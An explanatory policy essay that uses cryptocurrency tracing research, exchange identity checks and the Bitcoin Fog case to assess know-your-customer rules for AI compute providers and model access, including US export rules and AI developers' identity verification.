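# What cryptocurrency tracing and exchange identity checks suggest about know-your-customer rules for AI compute and models

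## What know-your-customer rules for AI compute and model access require

A know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires a business to ask customers who they are, check their answers, and watch for signs of abuse. Banks have followed such rules for decades. Exchanges, which trade cryptocurrency for ordinary money or other coins, have followed them for roughly ten years. Governments and AI companies are now trying the same idea with customers who rent the chips that train and run AI models, and with those who use the strongest models.

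Since November 19, 2026, a US export rule has depended on where a data center's customers are headquartered. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asks some of its users for a passport or similar document and sometimes a live photograph. The AI checks are too new for their results to show which misusers a know-your-customer requirement would catch. Cryptocurrency has a longer record, much of it public, of investigators tracing payments, exchanges checking identities and criminals trying to hide from both.

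### Three types of misuser and four outcomes

The answer depends mostly on how hard the misuser tries to hide their identity. A careless misuser acts under their own identity or leaves an easy link to it, such as someone who has a chatbot write phishing emails from an account they pay for with their own bank card. An assisted misuser has little skill and pays others for concealment, such as a fraudster who buys a chatbot account from a reseller after a stranger has passed the identity check for it. A sophisticated misuser is a person, group or state that uses skill and money to keep its identity out of every record, such as a military laboratory that rents chips through a trading company in a third country, with local directors and a believable business plan. A misuser can move between these types, since a single login from home can give investigators an easy link to someone who has otherwise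 been careful.

"Catch" is also a loose word, because an identity rule can have four different results. It may deter people from attempting misuse, or block them at sign-up. It may let the provider cut them off during use, after some of the harm is done. Or it may help investigators identify them afterwards, which doesn't undo the harm but can lead to an arrest, sanctions or a lawsuit.

In practice, a check can achieve one of these results without the others. If a provider closes an account a week after someone opened it with a stolen passport, it has cut off the misuser without identifying them. Someone who passes the check with a real passport and is traced by the police after doing the damage has been identified but not stopped. Deterrence is the hardest of the four to observe, because a misuser who gives up looks the same in a provider's records as one who moves to a service outside the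 rule. Moving to such a service is displacement, which is a success only for the provider.

### The parts of a KYC rule

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) is the most developed attempt to apply financial know-your-customer rules to AI. A compute provider is a company that rents out the chips on which customers train or run models, usually as a cloud service. The proposed scheme has six parts and draws on the duties of American banks.

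Identification means collecting details from the customer, such as a name, an address, a company number and a list of directors. On its own, it doesn't show whether those details are true.

Verification tests a customer's claimed identity against something the customer doesn't control, such as a government register, or an official document matched to a face. A good check shows that the document is real and that its holder was present, but not who will use the account later or for what. Experiments can measure how often such checks fail and how much it costs to defeat them.

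The third part is identifying the beneficial owner, the person or parent company that ultimately owns or controls a customer. The US definition that Egan and Heim cite covers anyone who exercises substantial control over a company or holds at least 25 percent of it. Five partners who each own a fifth would all fall below the ownership threshold, so they would count only under the vaguer test of control. Egan and Heim hoped that a new federal requirement for companies to declare their owners, in force from January 2024, would make shell companies less useful as cover. The US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from that requirement in March 2025, so American compute providers have less information for checking who owns or controls an American company than Egan and Heim expected.

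Monitoring covers what customers do, and it is the only part of know-your-customer rules with much chance of catching a misuser whose documents are in order. How much it reveals depends on what the provider can see. A bank sees payments, while a compute provider sees how many chips a customer uses, for how long, and how the customer wants them connected. Cloud contracts generally bar the provider from looking at the customer's code and data, and some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to look. Egan and Heim concede that a provider cannot always tell from outside whether a customer is training a large model or running one.

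Records help identify someone afterwards, for as long as the provider keeps them, but they don't stop anyone. The last part is reporting, in which the provider passes its suspicions to an authority that can combine them with what other firms have seen. This works only if firms file reports and the authority has people to read them.

Banks' experience is a warning for know-your-customer rules in AI. Egan and Heim recount that US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and that few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more evasion by customers, who split their cash into sums under the $10,000 reporting threshold, a practice known as structuring. Egan and Heim also quote an estimate that compliance cost financial institutions $40.7 billion in the US and $274.1 billion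 worldwide in 2022, though the estimate comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services.

### Why a public ledger and an identity check can name a person

A blockchain is a shared list of payments. Many computers hold copies of it, anyone can read it, and nobody can quietly change an old entry. Bitcoin's is the best known. Each entry shows an amount moving from one address to another at a given time, where an address is the public string of characters to which people send cryptocurrency. It works like an account number without a name, and one person can create as many as they like. So the ledger exposes nearly everything about a payment except who made it. (A few coins, Monero among them, hide the amounts and addresses as well.)

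Suppose a company pays a ransom to an address that the extortionist supplied. An investigator can watch the coins move from that address to a second and a third. Some of these addresses probably belong to the same person, and the investigator can guess which. If two addresses jointly fund one payment, for example, one person usually holds the keys to both. Grouping addresses this way is called clustering. It shows which addresses probably share an owner, but not the owner's name. The extortionist is likely to want dollars or euros eventually, though, and to send the coins to an exchange to get them. The investigator recognizes the exchange's address, serves the exchange with a legal demand, and receives the identity document and photograph of the customer whose account took the deposit. Linking a real name to an address or a cluster is called attribution.

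Tracing a payment to a person requires both the ledger, which shows where the coins went, and the exchange's record of the customer's name. A misuser can hide the path with a mixer, a service or program that pools many users' coins to obscure which incoming payment matches which outgoing one. They can also hide their name by using a forged document, a borrowed account or an exchange that never checked identities. A correct trace can then lead to the wrong person, such as a student who sold their login.

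A provider of chips or models can check a customer's passport just as an exchange can, but no public ledger records who sent which request to which model. Those records are in each company's private logs, which the company can delete on its own schedule. An outsider therefore cannot follow a customer from one provider to the next. This makes the AI problem harder than the cryptocurrency one and the identity check more important.

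A company that serves a model through its own website or programming interface can read a request for malicious code as it comes in, while a cryptocurrency exchange sees money arrive and can only infer the crime behind it. Compute providers mostly can't see such requests, which is one reason to treat checks on compute and model access separately.

### Checks on those who rent chips

Egan and Heim's scheme would apply only to customers whose total computation reached the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of 2023. They expected this to cover only a handful of models at the time. GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train. A provider already knows the chip type and hours used from its billing, so it can add up a customer's operations without reading the customer's data. Alerts would be triggered at, say, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. Customers who reached it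 would have to provide incorporation papers, the names of directors and beneficial owners, a general description of their purpose, and details of anyone to whom they sublet the chips. The provider would report customers who matched a high-risk profile, for example because of ties to a country of concern or unclear funding sources.

They also note that a customer could evade the rules by splitting one large project into several orders below the threshold, the equivalent of structuring, or by ordering through shell companies. Their main remedy is for providers to share customer information, which would replace a little of what the public ledger does for cryptocurrency. US antitrust law may prevent competitors from doing this, so they suggest legal guidance and cryptographic methods that let two firms identify shared customers without revealing the rest of their lists. They expect order-splitting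 to be awkward in any case, since developers want thousands of chips in one well-connected cluster and usually have to negotiate for them with a sales team.

A scheme of this design would not cover people who carelessly misuse a chatbot. Egan and Heim leave out the computing used to run finished models, and they acknowledge that some dangerous models need little computation to train. The customers the scheme would cover are the ones best able to defeat an identity check, since anyone who can spend $50 million on chips can also afford a shell company and a lawyer. But there are few such customers, so a government team could investigate each one by hand, as Egan and Heim suggest. No bank regulator can do that for millions of account holders.

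The US Commerce Department proposed a much broader rule in January 2024, building on a January 2021 executive order against malicious cyber activity. It would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers, whatever the size of the order. Providers would have had to collect at least each customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses they connected from. A second part would have required providers to report foreign customers who trained large AI models with potential for malicious cyber use. Commerce took comments until the end of April 2024 but had not issued a final rule when the Biden administration left office in January 2025. The new administration then revoked the 2023 executive order on AI that was the basis for the reporting requirement. Of the American proposals for compute,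 this one came closest to ordinary financial KYC, and it was the only one that would have affected an assisted misuser renting a few servers.

Policy since then has concentrated on China. Export controls barred the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies but left them free to rent the same chips elsewhere. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley traces this gap to guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Commerce's export control office, which said in 2009 and again in 2014 that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud.

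The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control a foreign person's use of restricted technology over a network where that use could pose a serious risk to national security. The Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) prints the bill in full. Representative Bill Huizenga, a supporter, said on the House floor, "You can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." The House passed the bill by 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to the bill tracker The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, where a vote was still pending on July 30, according to *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) by the law firm Freshfields.

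The bill that the House passed does not require American providers to adopt know-your-customer (KYC) controls, though people sometimes describe it as a KYC law. A coalition letter that FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, published in June says the Act would require such controls. The bill widens Commerce's powers and leaves the choice of countries, technologies and conditions to later regulations, as Freshfields point out. Commerce might well use those powers to require identity checks, but it would first have to write a rule.

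BIS acted without waiting for the Senate. Its interim final rule, a type that takes effect before the public has commented, is meant to stop companies getting around the chip controls "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries" (BIS, 2026). According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows the center will provide more than a set amount of computing to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The requirement also covers chips already abroad if their use later changes. Data centers that were serving such customers before the rule have 90 days, until mid-February 2027,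 to obtain a license. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt, according to Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026).

The threshold is 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance". A chip's rating is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. In an earlier rule (Federal Register, 2026), BIS gave Nvidia's H200 as an example of a chip rated below 21,000, so it would take more than 570 such chips to reach the threshold. The threshold applies to a single data center, or to several that work as one through a network, which addresses at least the simplest kind of order-splitting.

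The American threshold is a measure of speed, unlike Egan and Heim's running total. In the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, its 12,000,000 units equal 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 operations, a threshold that *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares with similar ones. A cluster at the American threshold would take about five months to perform 10^25 operations at its theoretical peak, and over a year at 40 percent of peak, which is more realistic for large training runs. The rule therefore covers customers much smaller than the largest developers, but not someone who needs only eight chips for a week.

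The rule's identity checks follow from the terms "knows" and "ultimate parent". US export law treats willful avoidance of the facts as knowledge, so a supplier gains nothing by not asking. The rule, as quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), calls for due diligence on "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in the embargoed countries. This is the beneficial-owner part of KYC without most of the rest. It covers where control of a customer lies but not what the customer does, so a ransomware gang with a parent company in Ohio would pass.

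A headquarters test also doesn't establish who uses the chips when the paperwork names a company in a permitted country. US officials suspect that this is the case with Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Johnson notes reports that some of those chips may have gone to China. The second half of the new rule responds to this concern by requiring licenses for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, except for companies headquartered in the US.

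One part of the export rules explicitly requires KYC. In January 2026, Commerce eased its policy on selling H200-class chips to China from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review, on several conditions. One condition in the Federal Register text is that the buyer runs "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. The applicant must also list remote users in eight places, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and users whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of those eight. The buyer, which may be Chinese, does the checking, and it is doubtful that an American agency could tell a rigorous check from a nominal one at that distance.

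### Checks on those who use models

Model access means using a model through its developer's website or programming interface, without holding a copy of it. Almost all AI misuse by careless and assisted people would happen this way, and the legal thresholds do not apply to it. Ansari finds that the EU, US and UK regimes all impose obligations on training but not on running finished models. KYC for model access is also a different task from KYC for training clusters, whose customers are large, identifiable and committed for months. A model developer receives huge numbers of small requests, many of them from software, and one customer's account may serve thousands of people through that customer's app.

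AI companies have designed the existing identity checks themselves. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, as it stood in August 2026, describes a selective check that users may face when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity" checks, or as part of other safety and compliance measures. Users must show a physical passport, driver's license or national identity card to a camera and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic does not accept scans, photocopies or digital IDs. It allows several attempts and says the check takes under five minutes.

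The document and selfie go to Persona Identities, a verification company, which holds them on Anthropic's behalf. Anthropic can view the records when it needs to, for instance to review an appeal, and says it discloses identity data to others only where valid legal process requires it. Investigators can therefore use legal process to identify a user afterwards, as they do with a cryptocurrency exchange, until Persona deletes the record under the retention limits Anthropic has set.

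Anthropic says it may ban a verified account for repeated violations of its usage policy, creation from an unsupported location, other breaches of its terms, or having a user under 18. Monitoring therefore continues after the identity check, and a misuser with a real passport may still lose the account. The published procedure has no step for finding the owner behind a corporate customer, and a selfie cannot establish who uses the account later. The selfie's limit hardly matters for careless misusers, who verify and use the account themselves, but an assisted misuser needs only to find someone else willing to take the selfie.

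In April 2025, OpenAI introduced an identity check for organizations that use its API. Someone at the organization presents a government-issued ID, and if the check succeeds, the organization gets access to more advanced models and features. Each ID can verify only one organization in any 90-day period. This limit increases the number of cooperating people or stolen documents needed for a network of accounts, which presumably raises the network's price, though a determined buyer can still get false accounts.

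Neither company's check covers models that developers have published for download. Anyone with suitable hardware can run such a model without an account, so misusers can easily switch to one if it can do what they need. Ansari also rated twenty ways of governing models in use, and judged that fifteen already have commercial technology behind them. He found them dependable only where the company serving the model cooperates and the user has low or medium skill. He found none adequate against a state that runs the service itself. These are one researcher's judgments, with a second rater on seven of the twenty, but this limit is to be expected, because an identity check can't work when the misuser is responsible for carrying it out.

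In February 2026, OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber program, which ties verification to a capability instead of the account. A request to find a way into a piece of software can come from a defender or an attacker, and the text alone often doesn't show which. Individuals can verify their identity to get fuller help with security work, and companies can apply on behalf of a whole team. A misuser who won't verify keeps their account and access to everything else, and loses only the help that OpenAI considers most dangerous.

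## Tests of blockchain tracing against seized and reported records

To trace a bitcoin payment to a named person, investigators must make several correct guesses in a row. Researchers have checked some of these guesses against records that show the right answer, such as the address list on a criminal service's seized server. In one test, labels from Chainalysis, the largest seller of tracing software, were almost never wrong but missed about three quarters of one service's addresses. Another team tested the most common address-grouping rule by itself, and it did much worse.

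### From an address to a name

Paying in bitcoin is a little like paying with banknotes, because the payer hands over whole sums received earlier, called inputs. If the inputs exceed the price, an extra output returns the difference to the payer as change, usually at a new address. Spending from an address requires its private key, a secret number used to sign the payment.

Suppose a blackmailer receives 3 bitcoin at address A. A month later, a single payment combines those 3 bitcoin with 2 from address B, and sends 4 to address C and 1 to address D. (This is an invented example, and it leaves out the network's fee.) An investigator would take five steps:

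1. Group the addresses that paid together. Someone signed for both A and B, so they probably have the same owner. This is the co-spend rule, also called the multi-input heuristic.
2. Guess which output is change. C has received coins before and D is new, so D is probably the change and C the recipient. The blackmailer's cluster is now A, B and D.
3. Label the recipient. The investigator once deposited some coins of their own at an exchange, and later saw the exchange spend them together with coins from C. By the co-spend rule, C belongs to the exchange.
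4. Follow the coins. Four bitcoin reached the exchange through C on a known date. If the blackmailer ever spends the bitcoin at D, the investigator can follow that too.
5. Request the customer's file. The exchange's books show whose account it credited for the deposit at C, and the investigator can get that customer's file with a subpoena or a similar legal demand.

The first four steps lead only to an account, so *Argumentation Schemes for Blockchain Deanonymization*, a 2023 paper on how investigators reason, treats a link to an exchange as arguably the most important label a cluster can have.

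Meiklejohn, Pomarole and colleagues (2013), in *A Fistful of Bitcoins*, combined these steps. The co-spend rule was already known, since Bitcoin's inventor had pointed out the weakness in the original design paper. The researchers added a way to label clusters on a large scale by becoming customers. They made 344 transactions with mining pools, wallet services, exchanges, shops and gambling sites. They knew which address in each transaction was their own, so the other had to belong to the service. They then extended each label to the whole cluster around that address, so a few hundred transactions could label many more addresses in a ledger that held about 12 million at the time. They also collected addresses that people had posted on forums, but trusted these less.

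Some services were hard to trace even though they weren't trying to be. Three of the ten wallet companies kept each customer's coins separate, so the companies' addresses seldom appeared together in a payment, and Meiklejohn and colleagues could link few of them. Transfers between two customers of the same exchange do not appear on the ledger, because the exchange only changes its own books.

Meiklejohn and colleagues concluded that an agency with subpoena power would be well placed to see who was paying whom, and that this made Bitcoin unattractive for large-scale money laundering. The claim about tracing has held up better than the claim about laundering. Bitcoin Fog, a mixer, ran for about ten years until 2021 and handled close to $336 million, according to L33tz and Baydakova's account of its operator's appeal.

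Investigators today mostly buy their labels from tracing companies or get them from other agencies. Errors can arise when these sources use different names for the same business. *Linking Cryptoasset Attribution Tags to Knowledge Graph Entities* (2025) gives the example of an exchange that one party lists as "btc-e" and another as "btc-e.com". A program that matches names exactly would treat these as two businesses, though a person would see that they are the same.

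### Guessing change and following long chains

The second step, guessing which output is change, is the least settled. In *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin*, Möser and Narayanan (2021) describe address clustering as "more intuitive than rigorous". Many of the studies they reviewed left out change addresses, while others used a single rule to find them, so two competent analysts can draw different clusters from the same ledger.

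Correctly guessing which address received the change matters most in a peel chain. Someone with a large sum makes a small payment, and the remainder goes to a new change address, which funds the next small payment. This sometimes repeats many times. An investigator who mistakes a payment for the change at any point starts following the recipient's money instead.

In *How to Peel a Million*, Kappos, Yousaf and colleagues (2022) followed such chains by comparing how wallet software constructs payments. Wallet programs differ in the type of address they create, in technical settings such as whether a payment can be replaced by one with a higher fee, and in whether they list the change first or last. If a cluster's earlier payments all match in these respects, the output later spent in the same way is probably the change. Only 0.02 percent of the outputs identified as change by this method were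 wrong, while the next-best method had an error rate of 12.7 percent.

This difference grows quickly along a chain. If errors are independent, an investigator using the next-best method has about a 26 percent chance of following ten steps without a mistake (0.873 to the tenth power). At an error rate of 0.02 percent, the chance is 99.8 percent. Kappos and colleagues also used their method to connect a withdrawal from an exchange account associated with Bitcoin Fog's alleged operator to a deposit in the mixer, a link they say all previous methods would have missed.

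The 0.02 percent error rate probably understates the error in tracing individuals. The ground truth came from Chainalysis, which had checked the clusters by hand, usually by asking the service concerned. None of the clusters belonged to an individual. Services tend to make payments with scripts, which behave consistently, whereas a person may change wallets twice in a year. The error rate also excludes change outputs that the method failed to identify.

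The co-spend rule has a well-known exception, the CoinJoin, in which several people build one payment together, each signing for their own coins, to hide who paid whom. An analyst who doesn't recognize a CoinJoin will treat strangers as one person. In the example above, if A and B had been spent together in a CoinJoin, the owner of B would appear to be the blackmailer. The error can spread well beyond the addresses in the payment, because the rule also merges every cluster they already belong to. Fröwis and colleagues (2019), in *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations*, warn that wrong clusters can lead to missed or even false convictions.

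Analysts can try to screen out such mergers. Kappos and colleagues trained a program to tell 60 sound clusters from 60 that contained CoinJoins, and it was right 89 percent of the time. That makes it useful as a warning, but one error in nine is a high rate when an arrest depends on the result. The problem was still open in September 2026, when *Refining Heuristic-Based Bitcoin Address Clustering with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) proposed another way to detect suspicious mergers.

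### Scores against ground truth

In an early large test of the co-spend rule on ordinary users, a researcher named Nick exploited a flaw in some wallet software that revealed which addresses belonged to the same wallet. Across 37,585 wallets, the rule linked an average of about 69 percent of each wallet's addresses. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering* (Harrigan and Fretter, 2016) attributes the rule's success mainly to people reusing addresses and merging coins unnecessarily. Both are habits, so the 69 percent reflects how careless users were at the time as much as how good the rule is.

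Criminal services have more reason to be careful. In *Ghost Clusters*, Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg (2025) used seized police records as ground truth for three of them: the mixer BestMixer and two online drug markets, Hansa Market and Wall Street Market. They first interviewed police investigators about their use of tracing software. They then compared Chainalysis's labels with the seized records by checking which addresses appeared in both, how money flowed, and what roles different addresses played in the service.

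Coverage, the share of a service's addresses that Chainalysis identified, ranged from 24.54 percent to 94.85 percent across the three services. False positives were below 0.5 percent for all three, so fewer than five of every 1,000 addresses attributed to one of these services would belong to someone else. Lubbertsen and colleagues call the labels a reliable lower bound, meaning that a service is at least as large as its labels indicate and may be several times larger.

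A label and the absence of one therefore deserve very different weight. If an investigator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an address belongs to a certain drug market and then finds no label for it, the chance falls to about 0.6 percent with the best coverage in the study. With the worst coverage it falls only to 7.7 percent, so the investigator has learned almost nothing. For a service that nobody has seized, the investigator doesn't know which of these cases applies.

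Moen (2025), in *Chainalysis Blockchain Data Proven Highly Accurate by Independent Study*, relays Chainalysis's account of this result, which gives the rate as "up to 94.85%" and leaves out the 24.54% figure. According to that account, the researchers meant to evaluate several companies but only Chainalysis took part, which is to its credit. Lubbertsen and colleagues did include a second provider in part of their analysis, and concluded from it that results for one company are hard to generalize to another.

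In *How Reliable Is the Multi-Input Heuristic for Bitcoin Address Clustering*, Müller, Elsner and colleagues (2026) used a different kind of ground truth, the addresses that European law required certain cryptocurrency companies to report as their own. They ran the plain co-spend rule on the ledger to see whether it would recover the same groups.

Among the reported addresses, the rule never merged two companies, and it correctly joined 71 percent of the pairs of addresses that belonged to the same company (a recall of 0.71). But one large company accounted for most of the correctly joined pairs. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of addresses, so one big company can dominate the score. For instance, a company with 1,000 addresses has 499,500 pairs, while ten companies with 20 addresses each have a total of 1,900. A rule that joined every pair in the big company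 and none in the other ten would still have a recall of 99.6 percent.

The first score also excluded every address that the rule had put in a cluster but nobody had reported. When Müller and colleagues scored the full clusters, precision (the share of what the rule grouped together that belonged together) was 0.36, and recall (the share of what belonged together that the rule found) was 0.44. For some companies the rule failed almost completely.

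The same clusters can produce both sets of scores. In a hypothetical case, a company reports 100 addresses, and the rule places 44 of them in a cluster with 78 addresses that no company has reported. A test limited to reported addresses would count 44 correct inclusions and no errors, even though only 44 of the cluster's 122 addresses, or 36 percent, are known to be the company's.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

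The false positive rate under 0.5 percent and the precision of 0.36 come from tests of different methods. Lubbertsen and colleagues tested Chainalysis, a commercial product that starts from the co-spend rule, then adds other rules, checks some clusters by hand and can leave a doubtful address unlabeled. Müller and colleagues tested the co-spend rule alone, so Chainalysis's extra steps presumably explain part of the gap.

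The ground truth also differed. A seized server can hold a service's complete list of addresses, which makes it fairly clear whether an extra address in the cluster is a mistake. A company reporting its own addresses may have forgotten some old ones, and if the rule correctly included them, they would have been counted as errors. The true precision could then be higher than 0.36, though the company would have to have omitted a great many addresses for it to be near 99.5 percent.

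The services also differed in kind. Two drug markets and a mixer are a narrow sample, and the reporting companies were legal businesses that may store their customers' coins quite differently. A company that keeps each customer's coins separate, like the three wallet services that Meiklejohn and colleagues could not map, would produce the near-complete failures that Müller and colleagues saw.

The two studies barely disagree on coverage. A recall of 44 percent falls within the range of 24.54 to 94.85 percent, and both teams found that the result depends heavily on the service. Their disagreement is about wrong inclusions. The Dutch figure is the better guide for a label that a careful vendor has already checked, while the European figure is better for a cluster that a police analyst has built with the co-spend rule alone. Müller and colleagues advise prosecutors and judges to consider both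 the service and the choice of score before relying on such a cluster to support a suspicion, a seizure or a conviction.

### The dispute over validation in the Bitcoin Fog case

A US court had to decide whether a jury could hear blockchain tracing evidence before either study existed. Prosecutors had charged Roman Sterlingov, a Swedish national, with running the mixer Bitcoin Fog. Their case relied partly on Reactor, Chainalysis's tracing program, though investigators also had other evidence linking him to the mixer. The defense called Reactor "junk science" and asked the judge to exclude it.

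American judges decide such requests under a rule of evidence and a Supreme Court precedent, *Daubert*. Money Laundering News' *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial* (2024) lists the four factors they weigh: whether anyone has tested the technique, whether it has gone through peer review, whether it has a known or potential error rate, and whether the relevant experts accept it. Norton Rose Fulbright's *When Blockchain Analytics Meet the Daubert Test* quotes official guidance from 2023 that the judge should also receive an estimate of the error rate "where possible".

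According to TFTC's *Justice in the Shadows*, which is critical of the ruling, Chainalysis and the government both admitted that Chainalysis's Reactor program had no known error rate and that no one had peer-reviewed its accuracy. The defense wanted to examine the source code, and Chainalysis (2023) proposed a court order to protect the code's secrecy, but the judge refused access. Thomson Reuters recounts that CipherTrace, a competing company, claimed blockchain forensics was more art than science.

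Judge Randolph Moss admitted the evidence. In an opinion of February 29, 2024, which Fortune (2024) quotes, he found substantial evidence that the software was "highly reliable—and, if anything, conservative". He reasoned in part that police forces around the world use blockchain analysis, an argument Fortune's reporter thought circular. The criticism is fair, because police may use a tool that produces good leads and then confirm them in other ways, so their use of it doesn't show how often it is wrong. A better argument for admission is that anyone can repeat co-spend clustering from the public ledger, by hand if necessary. Repeating the analysis would expose invented results, but not a CoinJoin that every analyst mistakes for an ordinary payment.

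The jury convicted Sterlingov in 2024, and the court sentenced him to 12.5 years in prison. In the fall of 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction and found the forensic evidence reliable enough, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*.

The Dutch study came out about eighteen months after Moss's opinion and gives some support to the word "conservative", at least for three services. But missing an address can also lead investigators to an innocent customer, even if every label they used was correct. If they don't recognize that an address in the middle of a path belongs to a mixer or an exchange, they may assume the coins leaving it still belong to the person who paid them in.

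*Hazy Transparency* (2026), an essay by contributors to a court brief against Chainalysis's tools, reposted by MEXC, raises a further objection: the Dutch test was too easy. Police had seized all three services long before the test, and tracing companies already knew about them and may have tuned their methods on them. Accuracy could be much lower on a service that nobody has yet investigated. More ground truth would answer this serious objection, but the number of seized servers is limited.

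The critics' own experiment is less persuasive. They took the public records of ten pools of Tornado Cash, a mixer on the Ethereum blockchain, rewrote the deposits and withdrawals as if they were CoinJoins on Bitcoin, and applied the co-spend rule. In every pool, the rule wrongly included at least 7 percent of outside addresses and missed at least 18 percent of the mixer's own. In four pools, both error rates were above 50 percent, worse than a coin toss. But analysts already know that the co-spend rule fails on CoinJoins, and a competent one would try to exclude them first. The critics concede that the test is "particularly brutal" and that the rule's assumptions do not hold for Tornado Cash at all. This leaves a narrower worry, that an investigator facing an unfamiliar service may not know whether the rule works for that kind of service.

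The lack of error rates for unfamiliar services matters less when investigators use a trace to request an exchange's customer file. The request needs only reasonable grounds, and the file can then confirm the trace or undermine it, for example by showing that the customer is a pensioner whose account received an unrelated payment. An innocent customer loses some privacy, which is a real but limited harm. The lack of error rates is hard to excuse when a conviction depends mainly on a cluster.

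### Repeated payments and missing clusters

A tracing company that has labeled only a small share of a service's addresses can still flag many of its customers, because most customers pay more than once. Suppose the company has labeled 25 percent of the addresses, close to the worst result in the Dutch study. One payment to a random address of the service then has a 25 percent chance of being flagged. If a customer makes five payments, each with its own independent chance, the probability that all five escape is 0.75⁵, or about 24 percent, so the company has a 76 percent chance of flagging at least one. With ten payments, that chance is 94 percent.

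An investigator may need only one flagged payment, because the customer's own cluster or the exchange's records can then reveal the other four. If the calculation held in practice, even poor tracing would catch most regular users of a criminal service.

A customer's payments often don't have independent chances of being traced, because a tracing company usually finds or misses addresses in groups. The co-spend rule applies a label to a whole cluster. If a drug market keeps its coins in four clusters of equal size and the company has labeled one, its coverage is 25 percent. But a customer whose payments all go to the same unlabeled cluster is as likely to escape detection after five payments as after one. Lubbertsen and colleagues found that certain key addresses matter a great deal for reaching high coverage, which suggests that missing one of them can leave many others undetected.

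Lubbertsen and colleagues also found that coverage changes over time. Suppose a company has labeled half of the addresses a service used in its first year and none from its second. If the service used the same number of addresses each year, average coverage is still 25 percent, but someone who became a customer in the second year will never be flagged. The table compares these invented cases, all with the same average coverage.

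| How the labeled addresses are distributed | 1 payment | 5 payments | 10 payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each payment has an independent 25 percent chance | 25% | 76% | 94% |
| 50 percent coverage in year one, none in year two; each customer pays in one year only | 25% | 48% | 50% |
| All of a customer's payments go to the same cluster, and one cluster in four has a label | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Real services probably fall somewhere between the first row and the last, so 76 percent is closer to an upper limit than to an estimate. Similarly, an AI company looking for a misuser with five accounts may not have five independent chances to find them. It does not if it links accounts by payment card and the misuser bought all five from one reseller who used a different card for each.

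Because the ledger is permanent, a tracing company that labels a cluster it had missed can identify every past payment to that cluster at once. Kappos and colleagues note that the allegations against Sterlingov, whom police arrested in 2021, drew on ledger entries from as early as 2011.

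## Measurements of how carefully mixer users hide

People who make mistakes are easier to trace, so the success of tracing depends partly on how many of those trying to hide do it well. Mixer users are a good group to measure because nearly all of them want to hide something. At BestMixer, one of the three services in the Dutch test of Chainalysis's labels, about half of the returning customers on the ordinary website disguised their internet connection every time. On Tornado Cash, simple mistakes gave away roughly 5 to 14 percent of withdrawals, depending on the blockchain.

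### How mixers work and how customers undo them

Customers send bitcoin to a central mixer's wallet and name the addresses where they want it back. The mixer pays those addresses with coins that earlier customers deposited, minus a fee, which at BestMixer was 0.5 to 3.5 percent. The ledger shows a payment into the mixer and, some time later, an apparently unrelated payment out. The mixer's operator knows which payments match, so customers have to trust the operator to delete its records. They also have to trust it to pay them, and some mixers have kept the coins.

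Tornado Cash is a program on Ethereum and several other blockchains that holds customers' coins itself, rather than leaving them with an operator. Each of its pools accepts deposits of one fixed size, such as 1 ether (Ethereum's currency). When a customer makes a deposit, their software picks a secret number and gives the program a scrambled version of it. To withdraw, the customer submits a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that they know the secret number behind one of the deposits without revealing which one. The amount doesn't reveal it either, because every deposit in a pool is the same size, and no central list links depositors to withdrawals.

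Suppose 1,000 people have each put 1 ether into a pool. An outsider who sees a withdrawal and knows nothing else has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the right depositor. If the withdrawal goes to an address that also made a deposit, the outsider can identify the depositor with little guesswork. That mistake also makes the other customers easier to identify. If 200 of the 1,000 make it, the outsider has only 800 candidates for each remaining withdrawal.

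### A police wiretap on BestMixer

Dutch police wiretapped BestMixer's servers, with gaps, from July 2018 until they shut the service down in May 2019. *Mixed Signals* (Miedema, Lubbertsen and colleagues, 2023) analyzed the recordings and confirmed 15,574 transactions on the bitcoin ledger, worth about $45 million, from at most 8,838 users. The median sum was $225, and the largest was just over $1 million.

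The recordings show the information customers gave the mixer, including the IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) they visited from. An AI company has similar logs for its own customers, so this study is closer to its situation than any study of a public ledger.

Of the 14,085 transactions with a recorded IP address, 61 percent were disguised in some way, most often with a rented server. The other 39 percent came almost entirely from ordinary home and mobile connections. About three quarters of those were in ten countries, led by Germany and the United States, where the police can probably get the subscriber's name from the internet provider. However, the subscriber may not be the person who used the mixer, and providers don't keep these records forever.

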